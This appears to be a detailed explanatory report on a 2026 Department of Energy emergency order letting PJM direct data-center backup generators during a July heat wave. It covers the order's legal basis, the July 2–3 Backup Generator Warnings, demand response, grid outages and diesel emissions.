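| Authority over backup generation at large loads, as a last resort | Granted |
| A threshold of 50 MW at one connection point | No minimum size |
| Utilities may disconnect large loads, where lawful | No express power to disconnect |
| Use in regional shortages, local shortages and line emergencies | Use before or during EEA 3 |
| Permission to run despite environmental limits | No express waiver, but the statute supplies one |

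The 50 MW threshold was new. Bryson said he wanted to give affected customers enough notice, and that PJM might choose a different number in later requests. He measured a site by its combined peak demand at each point where it connects to the grid. A campus with three 20 MW buildings would therefore qualify if they shared one connection, but not if each had its own. Smaller sites could also qualify, because Bryson said large loads would include "but not be limited to" those that met the threshold.

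Wright left out the 50 MW threshold and also removed the description of the customers from clause A. His May order had authorized PJM to direct generators "at data centers" and at other large industrial and commercial sites. The June clause covers backup generation resources without specifying the type of customer, so its wording alone could include a small shop's standby generator. PJM was unlikely to call on the shop, because other passages in the June order still refer to data centers and large loads, and PJM's own procedure covers only large loads. PJM could also apply the 50 MW threshold itself, since it was not required to use its authority over smaller sites.

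Bryson asked Wright to confirm that utilities could take "lawful actions" to carry out the order, "including by disconnecting large loads from utility source powers". His wording did not specify when a disconnection would be lawful. Wright quoted the request but did not include it in any of the ten clauses. According to the Department of Energy's docket page, PJM has authority to call on utilities to implement the order "as needed", the same general phrase as in May.

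The order was also vague about local emergencies. Bryson asked for authority that covered a shortage confined to the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones, as well as violations of an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit, which caps the flow over part of the grid to prevent outages from spreading. In the finding before clause A, Wright cited a shortage of generating facilities and "other causes", but did not mention transmission lines. He named transmission when he extended the order on July 3 in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026). Both versions tied the use of generators to EEA 3, which PJM's new procedure does not use for an overloaded line.

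### Why news reports called it curtailment

The order authorizes PJM to "direct backup generation resources" to operate. A summary of DiGangi (2026), *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*, instead described PJM as having approval to "curtail data centers and other large loads".

When a data center switches to its own generators, its owner sees generation start and PJM's dispatchers see demand on the grid fall, so both descriptions refer to the same act. The order covered only sites with backup power. "Curtail" is accurate from the dispatchers' point of view, but readers may take it to mean that PJM could order any data center to shut down. TMIA's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* notes that the May order also affected only large consumers with backup generation.

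The wording also matters legally, because Section 202(c) lets the Secretary require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity but doesn't mention reducing its use. An order to run a generator fits the word "generation", while an order to cut consumption would require a broader reading of the law. Wright's order describes "voluntary curtailment" as something NERC's standard already permits, and the compulsory use of generators as an additional tool.

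Clause A does not require data centers to stop drawing power from the grid, but switching to backup generators usually disconnects them from it. A standby generator typically feeds a site through a switch that connects the site to either the utility or the generator, not both.

### The separate order for power plants

On June 30, Wright signed a second emergency order for PJM, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-32* (2026), which concerned ordinary power plants. PJM had requested it on June 29 because air pollution permits and other restrictions might keep some plants from producing all the power they could. Anil (2026) described this request in a Reuters report that day on the declaration of an emergency in PJM's region, and did not mention backup generators.

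The two orders covered the same period but worked differently. The power plant order directed PJM to run listed plants if it needed them to keep the grid reliable, even above their permit limits. PJM expected that some might exceed limits on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxide, carbon monoxide or wastewater. The plants' electricity went to the grid for everyone's use. PJM did not have to be close to EEA 3 to run them, so it could turn to them much earlier in a shortage than to a data center's diesel engines.

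PJM could also add plants by writing to the department. According to the Department of Energy's docket page, PJM submitted updated lists on June 30, July 1 and July 2. It had to report each day which plants had used the permission. The backup generator order came with no list of sites, and PJM did not have to name generators until after it had directed them to run.

### How the order affects pollution limits

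Bryson asked Wright to allow backup generators to run "notwithstanding any applicable environmental limitations" in federal, state or local law. Wright's order included no such sentence and did not need one, because Congress had added a waiver to section 202(c) in 2015.

That waiver, in paragraph (3) of the statute, protects parties from civil or criminal liability under environmental law, and from lawsuits by private citizens, for actions necessary to comply with an emergency order. It also covers parties that comply voluntarily.

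The statute requires Wright to limit running hours and environmental harm, and clauses D and E of the June order are his response. Clause D allows the generators to run only at the times and on the terms that PJM sets. Clause E repeats the requirement from January to monitor and record emissions as far as feasible. These restrictions are light, since the order sets no maximum number of hours and does not require PJM to use batteries or cleaner engines before older diesels.

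Wright had already ruled in February that hours spent complying with an emergency order do not count toward permit limits. In that ruling, the Department of Energy quoted January 26 guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA treats running under these orders as emergency operation, which has no hour limit and does not count toward the 50 hours a year it allows certain engines for non-emergency use. For engines under these federal rules, this removed much of the doubt about running while the utility was still delivering power.

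A data center that started its engines before any instruction from PJM would have had difficulty claiming this protection, because it would have had to show that running them was necessary to comply with the order. It could point to the words about voluntary compliance, but clause D limits the generators to the times PJM determines. Owners who ran engines for demand response without such an instruction had the same problem, so they needed permits that allowed that use.

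Owners who did receive an instruction would have kept their protection even if a court later threw out the order, because paragraph (5) of the statute covers anything they had to do while the order was in effect. Complying first and disputing the order afterward is therefore fairly safe under pollution law. The statute does not protect them in the same way against other losses, such as a damaged engine or a claim from a tenant whose computers went down. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), written after the May order, says data center companies might pay more attention to these risks in their contracts.

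### Does the law reach a customer's own generators?

PJM and Wright relied on a 1935 law to direct equipment behind a customer's meter, and its wording gives them a good argument. Section 202(c) lists kinds of action, including "generation", without limiting them to particular kinds of company. The subsection just before it, on ordinary connections between power systems, lets the federal government give orders to a "public utility", and Congress could have set the same limit for emergencies. A diesel engine at a data center also generates electricity in the plain sense of the word.

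The Congressional Research Service's broad reading of the section supports this view. After the May order, Gibson Dunn's attorneys told clients that, with the department's approval, grid operators can require owners of private backup power to run it.

The opposing argument starts from the Federal Power Act, which generally leaves power plants and local distribution to the states unless it specifically provides otherwise. Data centers are end customers under state jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, an article about FERC's efforts to regulate how they connect to the grid. A challenger could add that a backup generator delivers power only to its owner. The other actions in the statute's list, "delivery, interchange, or transmission", involve moving electricity between places or parties, and the subsection's heading refers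 to the "connection and exchange of facilities". On this reading, "generation" means producing power for the grid, and Wright's order was in effect a compulsory cut in demand.

Wright has the better case on running the generators. The law does not qualify the word "generation", and it gives the Secretary broad discretion to decide what will best meet an emergency. A data center that supplies itself also frees grid power for others. The state-jurisdiction argument is weaker than it first appears, because section 202(c) is one of the act's specific exceptions.

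A federal power to disconnect data centers would be harder to defend. The statute mentions "temporary connections" but not disconnections, and cutting off a customer is nearly the opposite of requiring delivery. This may be why Wright twice declined to grant the power expressly, but he gave no reason either time.

### Challenges to the order

Anyone who wants to challenge an emergency order in court must first ask the Department of Energy for a rehearing within 30 days. On July 28, two days before that period ended, the department's docket page for the June 30 order listed PJM's applications and Wright's orders but no request for a rehearing. The data centers had little immediate reason to file one, since PJM had never told them to switch and they had at most had to prepare to do so.

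The short duration of these orders is another obstacle to challenging them in court. An article in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, discussed this problem in connection with the Michigan coal plant case. Even the 90-day maximum for orders that conflict with environmental law is often too short for court review. A three-day order would expire before the parties had written their first briefs. A court can still hear such a case if the same dispute is likely to recur.

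The Michigan case, over the J.H. Campbell coal plant, is the closest guide to how judges might treat the June order. Consumers Energy, the plant's owner, had planned to close it in May 2025. At the hearing, a lawyer for the department argued that Congress had left it to the Secretary alone to decide "how much risk is too much risk", S&P Global reported. The government also asked the court to leave the Campbell order in place for the time being even if the judges found no emergency on the evidence before them.

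The judges rejected the department's position and canceled the order on September 11, 2026. Their decision was unanimous (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). They concluded that the evidence did not show a genuine, imminent emergency (Jones, 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power*). They also objected that the department's definition of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

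The court was therefore willing to review the Secretary's judgment that an emergency existed. The June order would probably survive that review, because PJM had forecast demand for particular days and thought it might run short of its required reserve. The ruling did not settle whether section 202(c) covers customers' generators, because the Campbell plant was an ordinary power station.

The judges' concern about frequent intervention could matter more for the series of orders than for the one in June. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists six orders covering backup generators in PJM's region between May and October, not counting extensions. Two of them came after the ruling. In the June order, Wright also discusses long-term problems for several paragraphs, including the growth of data centers and the slow construction of power plants. Under the department's own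 regulations, utilities should not use emergency orders to solve failures of planning, and a challenger could argue that a shortage that returns with every spell of hot weather is such a failure. PJM would answer that people who lose power in a blackout need it immediately, whatever caused the shortage.

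## July 1 to 7: the heat wave, the warnings and whether any data center was curtailed

PJM came close to using Wright's order in early July but did not. On the evenings of July 2 and July 3, it issued a Backup Generator Warning, the notice to utilities that large loads might soon have to leave grid power. It lifted each Warning within three hours and did not issue a Backup Generator Action, the instruction to switch to backup generators. No data center moved to its own generators under the order. PJM instead reduced power use by customers with demand response contracts and cut its exports to neighboring grids.

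### The first days of the heat wave

The heat built up in the west of PJM's region on June 29 and peaked from July 1 to July 3. On July 2, the region's average high, weighted by each area's electricity demand, was a record 97°F (Dajewski, 2026, *June Hot Weather Operations*). Washington reached 101°F that day and Philadelphia 102°F. On the warmest night of the week, Philadelphia did not cool below 83°F, so air conditioners there had to keep running.

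Demand peaked at about 161,600 MW on July 1, roughly 2,000 MW above the forecast in Bryson's request to Wright, but PJM did not call on demand response. PJM had declared an EEA 1 on June 30, and on the afternoon of July 1 it declared another for July 2. DiGangi reported that by the morning of July 2, PJM expected that day's demand to break the 2006 record.

### July 2, hour by hour

PJM (2026) recorded when each emergency step started and ended in its operations summary for July. The table below combines those times with the demand response times that Baker presented to members, all in Eastern time.

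| Time on July 2 | What PJM did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | Called pre-emergency demand response with two hours' notice | Whole region |
| 12:30 p.m. | Called pre-emergency demand response with one hour's notice | Whole region |
| 3:45 p.m. | Called pre-emergency demand response with 30 minutes' notice | Eastern zones |
| 4:45 p.m. | Made the same 30-minute call | Western zones |
| 5:00 p.m. | Declared EEA 2 and called emergency demand response | Whole region |
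| 5:18 p.m. | Ordered power plants to their emergency maximum | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 5:32 p.m. | Issued the Backup Generator Warning | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 5:36 p.m. | Issued the Deploy All Resources Action | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion |
| 5:55 p.m. | Recorded the day's highest demand, 162,713 MW | Whole region |
| 8:20 p.m. | Lifted the Backup Generator Warning | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
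| 8:30 p.m. | Ended the Deploy All Resources Action | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion |
| 8:40 p.m. | Let power plants return to normal limits | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 9:00 p.m. | Released emergency demand response | Whole region |
| 9:30 p.m. | Released pre-emergency demand response | Whole region |

Until 5 p.m., PJM was following a plan. It timed the first two calls so that both groups of customers would start cutting their power use at 1:30 p.m., hours before the peak. It saved the customers who could cut back fastest for later in the afternoon, and everyone in the pre-emergency program was due to have cut back by 5:15 p.m.

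PJM took the next steps much faster. Within 36 minutes, it declared EEA 2, pushed power plants to their emergency maximum, issued the Warning and called on every remaining resource around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia. Some of the emergency demand response could not arrive in time for the peak. Customers with one hour's notice had until 6:00 p.m. to cut back, and those with two hours' notice had until 7:00 p.m. The delay had little effect on PJM because the emergency part of the program amounts to only about 230 MW, but it suggests that PJM had not expected to need emergency demand response. In the three worst-affected zones, PJM used the Deploy All Resources Action to override the notice periods and tell demand response customers to cut back at once.

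If PJM had issued a Backup Generator Action at 5:32 p.m. instead of a Warning, data centers would have had until 5:47 p.m., eight minutes before the peak, to switch to backup generators. PJM's log does not include how many megawatts it expected to need from them, although the new procedure calls for that figure. PJM may have given it to the transmission owners separately.

PJM logged the Warning under "Transmission Security", its heading for overloaded lines, rather than as a response to a region-wide shortage. Wright's order tied the use of backup generators to EEA 3, so a data center that received an Action that evening could have argued that the order did not cover an overloaded line. PJM would have had a reasonable answer, because EEA 2 was in force across the region and PJM was short of both generation and transmission capacity.

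### What went wrong

PJM had forecast demand fairly accurately. Before accounting for demand response, the peak was about 1% higher than it had predicted on July 1. The unexpected problem was a loss of generation. In a July 10 statement covered by Micek (2026) for S&P Global, PJM said that some generators tripped offline (disconnected from the grid without warning) around 5 p.m. AsiaOne's *Eastern US power grid operator orders emergency curbs as electricity use nears* (2026) described a "sharp and sudden drop" in generation, which forced PJM to use expensive standby plants. Dajewski did not name the plants that failed.

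According to Dajewski's preliminary data, 18,363 MW of generation was out of service at the peak, up from 14,856 MW at the previous day's peak. PJM put forced outages at 18,100 to 19,400 MW for July 2 to 4, compared with an average of 12,800 MW on the ten highest summer peak days of the previous three years. Hanson's (2026) review for ReliabilityFirst, *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, used the 18,100 MW figure for July 2.

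Part of the excess may come from how PJM classified outages, since it counted any plant that missed its June 29 deadline for returning from maintenance as a forced outage. That would not explain why outages rose by another 3,500 MW between the peaks of July 1 and July 2.

The failures left PJM worse off than in the extreme case it had planned for. In May, Patel had calculated that PJM could meet a peak of 169,100 MW with 6,700 MW of demand response, assuming 12,800 MW of outages. Demand on July 2 came within 1,000 MW of that peak before demand response, but outages were about 5,600 MW higher. By Patel's method, PJM would have needed the following amount of demand response to serve everyone and keep its full 3,500 MW of primary reserve:

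168,158 + 3,500 − (165,900 − 5,563) = 11,321 MW

PJM expected only about 6,100 MW. Wind and solar power probably made up much of the difference. At the peak, wind and solar farms produced about 13,700 MW, which is total demand minus what other sources had to supply. Patel had likely counted on much less, since removing all the wind and much of the solar power lowered the May estimate by only 3,900 MW. During the heat wave, PJM also relied on about 3,250 MW from ordinary power plants that ran beyond their permit limits under Wright's separate order.

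#### The evening loss of solar power

Solar output falls in the early evening while air conditioners are still running hard. Grid operators therefore watch "net load", which is demand minus wind and solar output. Gas, coal, nuclear and other sources have to cover this remainder.

On July 2, net load (demand minus wind and solar output) was 148,990 MW when total demand peaked, then rose to 153,498 MW. Other sources therefore had to supply about 4,500 MW more after the peak in total demand. Since total demand was already falling, wind and solar output must have dropped by more than that. This helps explain why PJM kept the Warning in force until 8:20 p.m., almost two and a half hours after total demand peaked. Dajewski listed the later net load peak among the day's challenges, both for having enough power and for delivering it.

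#### The limits on power lines

PJM also had trouble getting power to where people needed it. Dajewski reported that power flows into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones reached their safe limits.

When the failure of one line or transformer would overload another, PJM warns the local utility that it may have to cut off customers nearby. The log lists six of these notices for Dominion's zone between 5:00 and 5:27 p.m., just before the Backup Generator Warning. Each time, PJM noted that no power plant or switching of lines was available to solve the problem, so the only remaining option was to reduce demand. A data center on the right part of the network could have done that by moving to its own generators.

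AsiaOne reported that spot electricity prices in the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion area passed $2,500 per megawatt-hour that week, up from about $40 when the grid is not under strain. Analysts attributed most of the increase to the cost of getting power across congested transmission lines.

### July 3 and the second Warning

On Friday, July 3, PJM first called on customers at 11:00 a.m., according to its *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026). At 2:00 p.m., three hours earlier than on Thursday, PJM declared EEA 2 and called emergency demand response. All of these customers had to cut back by 4:00 p.m. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM wanted more reserves for the evening peak.

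These calls were the "emergency curbs" in AsiaOne's headline, and they applied only to customers with demand response contracts.

Demand was lower than PJM had forecast. Dajewski put the peak at about 159,400 MW, nearly 9,000 MW below Thursday's peak measured the same way. Dajewski attributed the lower-than-forecast demand to the holiday weekend and an error in the temperature forecast. Outages were still high, at 18,071 MW.

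Although demand was lower, the area around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia again needed emergency measures. At 5:03 p.m. PJM ordered power plants there to raise output to their emergency maximum. At 5:22 p.m. it issued the second Backup Generator Warning, this time only for Dominion's zone. It ended both measures at 7:50 p.m. and did not repeat the Deploy All Resources Action.

Overloaded lines were probably the main reason for this Warning. PJM issued nine more notices about vulnerable equipment in Dominion's zone that day, including one in the same minute as the Warning. Only nearby data centers could have taken much load off that equipment, so it made sense for PJM to warn a single zone.

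### The extension to July 7

On July 3, with Wright's first order about to expire, PJM asked for an extension through Monday, July 6, and Wright signed one the same day. The extension, Department of Energy Order No. 202-26-33A, took effect when the first order expired and ran until 11:59 p.m. on July 7, a day longer than PJM had requested. Micek reported that PJM's July 10 statement gave July 6 as the end date, but the date in the order is July 7.

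The extension order contains the strongest official description of how close PJM came to using the generators. Drawing on PJM's application, Wright wrote that conditions during the July 2 evening peak "nearly compelled" PJM to direct them to run. The log supports this description, though PJM had a reason to stress the danger because it was asking for more time under the order. By 5:36 p.m., PJM had called all of its demand response and told every power plant in the worst-affected zones to produce as much as it could. It had also issued the Warning, so the Action was the next step for data centers. Micek reported that Dajewski told members PJM had used every generator available that day.

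PJM has not disclosed enough to show how close it came to issuing the Action. Dajewski did not say how much reserve remained at 5:32 p.m., or which further failure would have led PJM to issue it.

The case for an extension was weaker for the weekend, when PJM expected demand of about 140,000 MW at midday on both July 4 and July 5, more than 22,000 MW below Thursday's peak. Its application relied on the continuing hot weather and the strain on equipment. PJM had some basis for this. It had coordinated several emergency repairs to transmission equipment around midnight to have it back for the peak hours, and on Friday afternoon it had issued an alert that it might need demand response in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones on Saturday.

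In the end, thunderstorms brought cooler weather over the weekend. PJM called no more demand response that week, and the extension expired unused.

### The evidence that PJM never issued the Action

PJM has repeatedly said that it did not use its authority to curtail data centers. In a July 3 account published by the American Public Power Association, PJM said it had not needed to move data centers to backup generation. *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026) reports that PJM's spokesman, Shields, confirmed that it had not used the authority. On July 10, PJM stated that it had never issued the Action. Later that month, it told Hoplamazian, in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*, that it had not required any data center or other large power user to switch to backup generation. On October 15, PJM's head of system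 operations wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026) that PJM still had not used the authority.

These five statements all come from PJM, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one would be. The log is better evidence because PJM prepared it for a committee on system operations, whose members would know if they had received an Action. It lists both Warnings, with times to the minute, and no Action up to July 28.

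The log omits some events, such as the demand response calls that PJM made at 11:00 a.m. on July 3, so a missing entry does not prove that nothing happened. But an Action would have been much harder to overlook, because many people at utilities and data centers would have known about it within minutes.

ReliabilityFirst, which received updates from PJM during the heat wave, provides some outside confirmation. Hanson wrote in its review that the backup generator measure "was not exercised" and found that PJM and its members had avoided customer blackouts. But the review relies heavily on PJM's own presentations, so it is only partly independent.

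If PJM had used the backup generators, it would also have had to send the Department of Energy a list of them within a day. The department did not require PJM to publish the list, so the lack of a public one is only weak evidence that the generators were not used. A comparison with the separate order for ordinary power plants provides stronger evidence. Dajewski reported that under that order, 94 generating units at 17 plants had run beyond their permit limits for a total of 1,107 hours, and that PJM had reported their use to the department daily. For backup generators, Dajewski reported only that Wright had granted the order and that PJM had issued the Warnings.

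Some data centers ran their diesel generators on those days under paid demand response contracts. The evidence doesn't rule out that others switched to backup power on their own initiative when they heard about a Warning. Neither would mean that PJM had used its authority under the order.

### What PJM did curtail

Demand response was the largest cut. The firms that manage it expected to reduce demand by about 6,113 MW on July 2 and 5,037 MW on July 3. They had reported how much they thought their customers could cut, and PJM averaged those reports over the hours from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. Baker's presentation shows that the numbers were expectations, although PJM's July 10 statement presented them as preliminary performance. No one had yet measured how much the customers actually cut.

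Both figures are well below the 7,800 MW that PJM had counted on in May. The holiday may explain some of the shortfall on July 3, because a factory already closed for a long weekend has little left to turn off.

PJM also cut its exports to the Midwest and other neighboring areas. Dajewski's figures for these cuts add up to about 26,500 megawatt-hours over the heat wave, as much electricity as 6,113 MW of demand response would save in a little over four hours. Most of the canceled sales were "non-firm", which a grid operator can cut first when it runs short. About 4,000 megawatt-hours came from firm sales, which have higher priority for delivery. Hanson reported that the cuts made PJM a net importer for part of July 3 and July 4.

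At the same time, PJM canceled about 12,200 megawatt-hours of imports despite the shortage, because some of that power would have worsened the overload on the power lines. It used a NERC procedure called transmission loading relief, in which grid operators cancel sales between regions when the power would flow over a line that is already full.

Households without demand response contracts kept their power throughout. PJM never reached the voltage reduction or load shedding.

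### Whether July 2 set a record

News reports disagreed on whether demand on July 2 was a record. Micek reported an estimated all-time high of 168,158 MW, while Storrow reported about 162,000 MW, the second-highest ever. Both reports can be right because PJM publishes more than one measure of peak demand.

| Measure | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Average power served from 5 to 6 p.m. on July 2 | About 162,045 |
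| Highest moment on July 2, at 5:55 p.m. | 162,713 |
| Previous record, August 2, 2006 | 165,563 |
| Unrestricted peak from 5 to 6 p.m. on July 2 | 168,158 |

The unrestricted peak is an estimate of what demand would have been if PJM had not called on demand response. PJM adds the reductions back because it would otherwise have had to supply that power. Subtracting them again gives the amount the grid served on average during that hour:

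168,158 − 6,113 = 162,045 MW

The result is slightly lower than the 5:55 p.m. figure because demand varies within the hour. The 2006 record is also an hourly figure, so the hourly numbers make the fairest comparison. On July 2, PJM served about 3,500 MW less than the 2006 record, but without demand response, demand would have been about 2,600 MW above that record.

The new record therefore depends on how much customers actually cut. If the rest of PJM's estimate is right, cuts of about 3,520 MW during the peak hour, or 58% of what the firms had expected, were needed to push the unrestricted figure past the 2006 record. If customers cut more than that but less than expected, the peak would still be a record, but it would be lower than 168,158 MW.

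Storrow's "second-highest" ranking is less certain. PJM lists a summer peak of 163,853 MW for July 21, 2011, which would put the power served on July 2 in third place, but the two numbers are not comparable if PJM also added demand response back into the 2011 figure.

PJM had expected to confirm the record in September. Its spokesman Dan Lockwood told Micek on July 10 that PJM had not yet confirmed it and that measuring the demand response would take 60 days. The last of the meter data was due on September 14. On October 15, Souder still called the record preliminary and gave it as "approximately 168,000 MW".

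## How data-center operators, utilities, regulators and residents responded

PJM never issued a Backup Generator Action, so no data center had to decide whether to obey one. The data-center industry promised to cooperate, and utilities asked households to save power. Residents and environmental groups objected to diesel engines running near homes. Some data centers ran their engines in July for reasons other than Wright's order.

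### What the industry said

Soon after Wright signed the order, Aaron Tinjum, vice president of energy at the industry group Data Center Coalition, said that data centers would work with utilities and grid operators, "using backup power if directed and where appropriate" (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026, *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid*). He said the aim was to keep Americans and first responders connected to the services they rely on.

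The coalition accepted the order in principle, but the phrase "where appropriate" makes compliance sound more optional than it was. Once PJM gave the instruction, a data center had to run its generators unless they served a critical need. Tinjum's mention of first responders suggests one way to claim that exemption, since a commercial data center may host software that emergency services use.

It is unclear whether Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Equinix, which all have data centers in northern Virginia, took their own public positions. Digital Realty, another large operator there, said it ran its generators in July because of a different program.

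### Digital Realty and the smoke over Ashburn

On July 3, as the temperature in Ashburn, Virginia, reached 102°F, dark smoke rose over ACC9, a Digital Realty data center. Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026) describes a video and photos of the smoke. Digital Realty said it had turned on diesel generators as part of a PJM program that reduces the load on the grid during peak demand. Other large customers also ran diesel generators, according to Business Insider.

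The program was demand response. PJM called on participants throughout its region that day, including those in Dominion's zone, which includes Ashburn. Baker's schedule shows that pre-emergency participants had to start cutting their use between noon and 1:30 p.m., depending on their contracts, and could stop at 9:00 p.m. Emergency participants had to start between 2:30 and 4:00 p.m. and could stop at 8:45 p.m. If ACC9 ran its engines for its whole commitment, they ran for about five to nine hours.

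People could easily have mistaken the smoke for a result of the federal order, because PJM issued its Backup Generator Warning for Dominion's zone at 5:22 that afternoon, while demand response was in effect, and news reports also described the demand response cuts as orders. McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters that the cuts applied to customers whose contracts pay them for "mandatory consumption cuts during emergencies".

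| | Demand response | Wright's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must respond | Customers that signed up in advance | Large loads with backup power, unless exempt |
| What sets it off | PJM's call to the customer's broker | A Backup Generator Action, passed on by utilities |
| Payment | Yes | None in PJM's procedure |
| Pollution rules | The generator's permit still applies | Waived as far as compliance requires |
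| Used on July 3 | Yes | No |

The pollution rules matter most for ACC9. In 2016 the EPA issued guidance after a court struck down federal provisions on emergency engines. In March 2026, PJM told brokers that use on-site generators for demand response to understand and act on those rules. The waiver in Wright's order did not apply, so Digital Realty needed permits that allowed generators to run for demand response.

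Business Insider, citing PJM's published information, reported that data centers make up around 5% of those enrolled in demand response. That could mean 5% of the customers or 5% of the power they offer to cut. PJM's *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2026) calculates shares by type of business in megawatts, so the 5% probably refers to power. In February, 20,883 locations had committed 8,821 MW to load management. Five percent of that is about 440 MW, or 390 MW using the 7,800 MW that PJM counted on for the summer.

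All customers in Dominion's zone, including factories and shops, had together committed only 779 MW, a small amount for a region with so many data centers. This low enrollment is the best argument for an order like Wright's, because most data centers had not promised to leave the grid when power ran short.

### What running on diesel costs an operator

The fuel for one evening is affordable for a large data center. A big diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 60 MW site that ran for four hours would need:

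60 MW × 4 hours × 70 gallons per megawatt-hour = 16,800 gallons

At an assumed $4 a gallon, this fuel would cost about $67,000, or $280 per megawatt-hour. During the heat wave, the day-ahead price at PJM's West Hub, a benchmark for wholesale power, reached $479.27 per megawatt-hour, S&P Global reported. An operator paying that price would have saved money by running on diesel, while one with a fixed rate below $280 would have lost money. The program also pays demand response participants.

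Operators may worry more about using up their fuel than about paying for it. PJM would issue an Action only when rolling blackouts were close, which is when operators most want full tanks. If many sites then ordered diesel on the same night, deliveries could be slow. Long runs also wear out engines that operators bought for occasional use, so the engines need maintenance sooner.

The most expensive risk is that a transfer to backup power fails and the computers shut down. Companies such as Digital Realty rent data-center space to other businesses under contracts that typically promise almost uninterrupted power. A landlord that disconnected from a working grid and then lost power might owe its tenants compensation, even if it was following a federal order.

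Operators prepare for such transfers because an ordinary outage would force them to switch to their own power. Under an Action, however, they take the risk while the grid is still working. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, nevertheless called the orders "probably a win-win". According to Hoplamazian, he reasoned that data centers might have to pay to run their generators but would help avoid outages and the resulting bad publicity.

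### What utilities asked of their customers

Utilities had to prepare both the large customers that might need to switch and the households whose power PJM was trying to protect. Their public statements were almost all addressed to households.

In Maryland, Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) and Potomac Edison asked customers to set thermostats higher, grill outdoors, and wait until late evening to use ovens, dryers and dishwashers (Condon, 2026, *Amid high heat, power demand in PJM territory could set records*). The utilities presented these voluntary steps partly as a way to lower bills. Waiting until late evening made sense on July 2, because PJM did not lift its last emergency measures until 9:30 p.m.

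BGE told the Baltimore Sun that it was watching the heat closely so that it could respond to higher demand and possible brownouts. "Outages can still occur when the grid is strained," a spokesperson wrote (Hille, 2026, *A heat wave is coming to Maryland*).

At 5:36 p.m. on July 2, PJM's Deploy All Resources Action covered the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones. The instructions in PJM's log call for dispatchers to notify their management, advise considering public appeals to save electricity, and notify government agencies where applicable. Demand peaked for the day at 5:55 p.m., so a new appeal could have done little to lower the peak, though it might have helped later in the evening as solar output fell.

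Neither Dominion nor Pepco appears to have said publicly how it would carry out a transfer under the June order. Dominion also did not respond to a request for comment on the January order, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. PJM's presentations on the heat wave do not include the totals of switchable load that the utilities had to report to it on July 2 and 3, which would be the best evidence of how well the utilities had prepared.

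PJM's public explanation may have added to the confusion about who would give the instruction. *Operator Warns of Record Power Demand as Heat Continues* (Beasley, 2026) reported PJM's announcement that the order would "allow local utilities to direct data centers" and other large customers to use backup generation. But the decision was PJM's, and its procedure had utilities relay the instruction. A customer that had read only the announcement might have expected its utility to decide.

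Baker said the successes during the heat wave included "excellent advanced coordination" with PJM's internal stakeholders and neighbors, a description that does not specifically cover data centers. Junbo Zhao, who studies power systems at Dartmouth, told Hoplamazian that grid operators and data centers lack "dedicated coordination with each other".

#### An unplanned transfer in northern Virginia

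In late July, a transmission line failed, and data centers in northern Virginia that together drew 2,970 MW left the grid and switched to backup power. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to disconnect. In all, about 3,800 MW switched without warning, Brian Starling, who runs Dominion's system operations center, said in an account published by PJM. PJM might have wanted a reduction of that size on July 2, but nobody had asked for this one. Hoplamazian, citing Reuters, reported that voltage disturbances extended as far as Chicago.

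Dominion had not expected data centers to switch to backup power. Ed Baine, its chief of utilities, said the company normally expects them to "ride through these momentary events", Baxtel reported.

The incident suggests that a large transfer is physically possible. The 3,800 MW exceeded the 3,600 MW shortfall Patel had calculated for an extreme peak that coincided with a gas failure. The incident also shows why PJM would need to control the timing. An Action would specify a number of megawatts and a 15-minute limit, so dispatchers could prepare for the drop in demand. But if most sites waited until the last minute, the grid could face a smaller version of the same problem.

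### What the engines emit

Most of the opposition was about air pollution. The EPA ranks diesel engines in tiers by how much they may emit, with Tier IV the cleanest. Most backup generators at data centers are Tier II, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026).

Federal standards for large Tier II generators allow 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons, and 0.2 grams of fine particles, per kilowatt-hour. For Tier IV the limits are about 0.9 grams and 0.03 grams. If a 60 MW data center ran for four hours at those limits, it would emit:

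| | Tier II | Tier IV |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons | About 1,540 kg | About 210 kg |
| Fine particles | 48 kg | 7 kg |

Actual emissions vary with the engine and its load, but the table shows a large difference between the two types of generator, which the order treated the same.

Backup generators also emit more of these pollutants than large power plants or solar and wind farms, The New York Times (2026) reported. They are often closer to people, too. State auditors found that a third of Virginia's data centers are within 500 feet of homes or schools, according to Wittenberg and Storrow. A hot, sunny afternoon is a bad time to run the generators because sunlight turns nitrogen oxides into ozone, the main ingredient of summer smog.

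### What Virginia permits and what its regulators can see

Wittenberg and Storrow, citing state data, reported that Virginia has recently approved over 8,000 diesel generators for data centers. Ann Bennett of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter told Inside Climate News that the total was about 10,000, including about 2,000 non-emergency generators. The two figures are compatible if the state's count left out most of the non-emergency ones.

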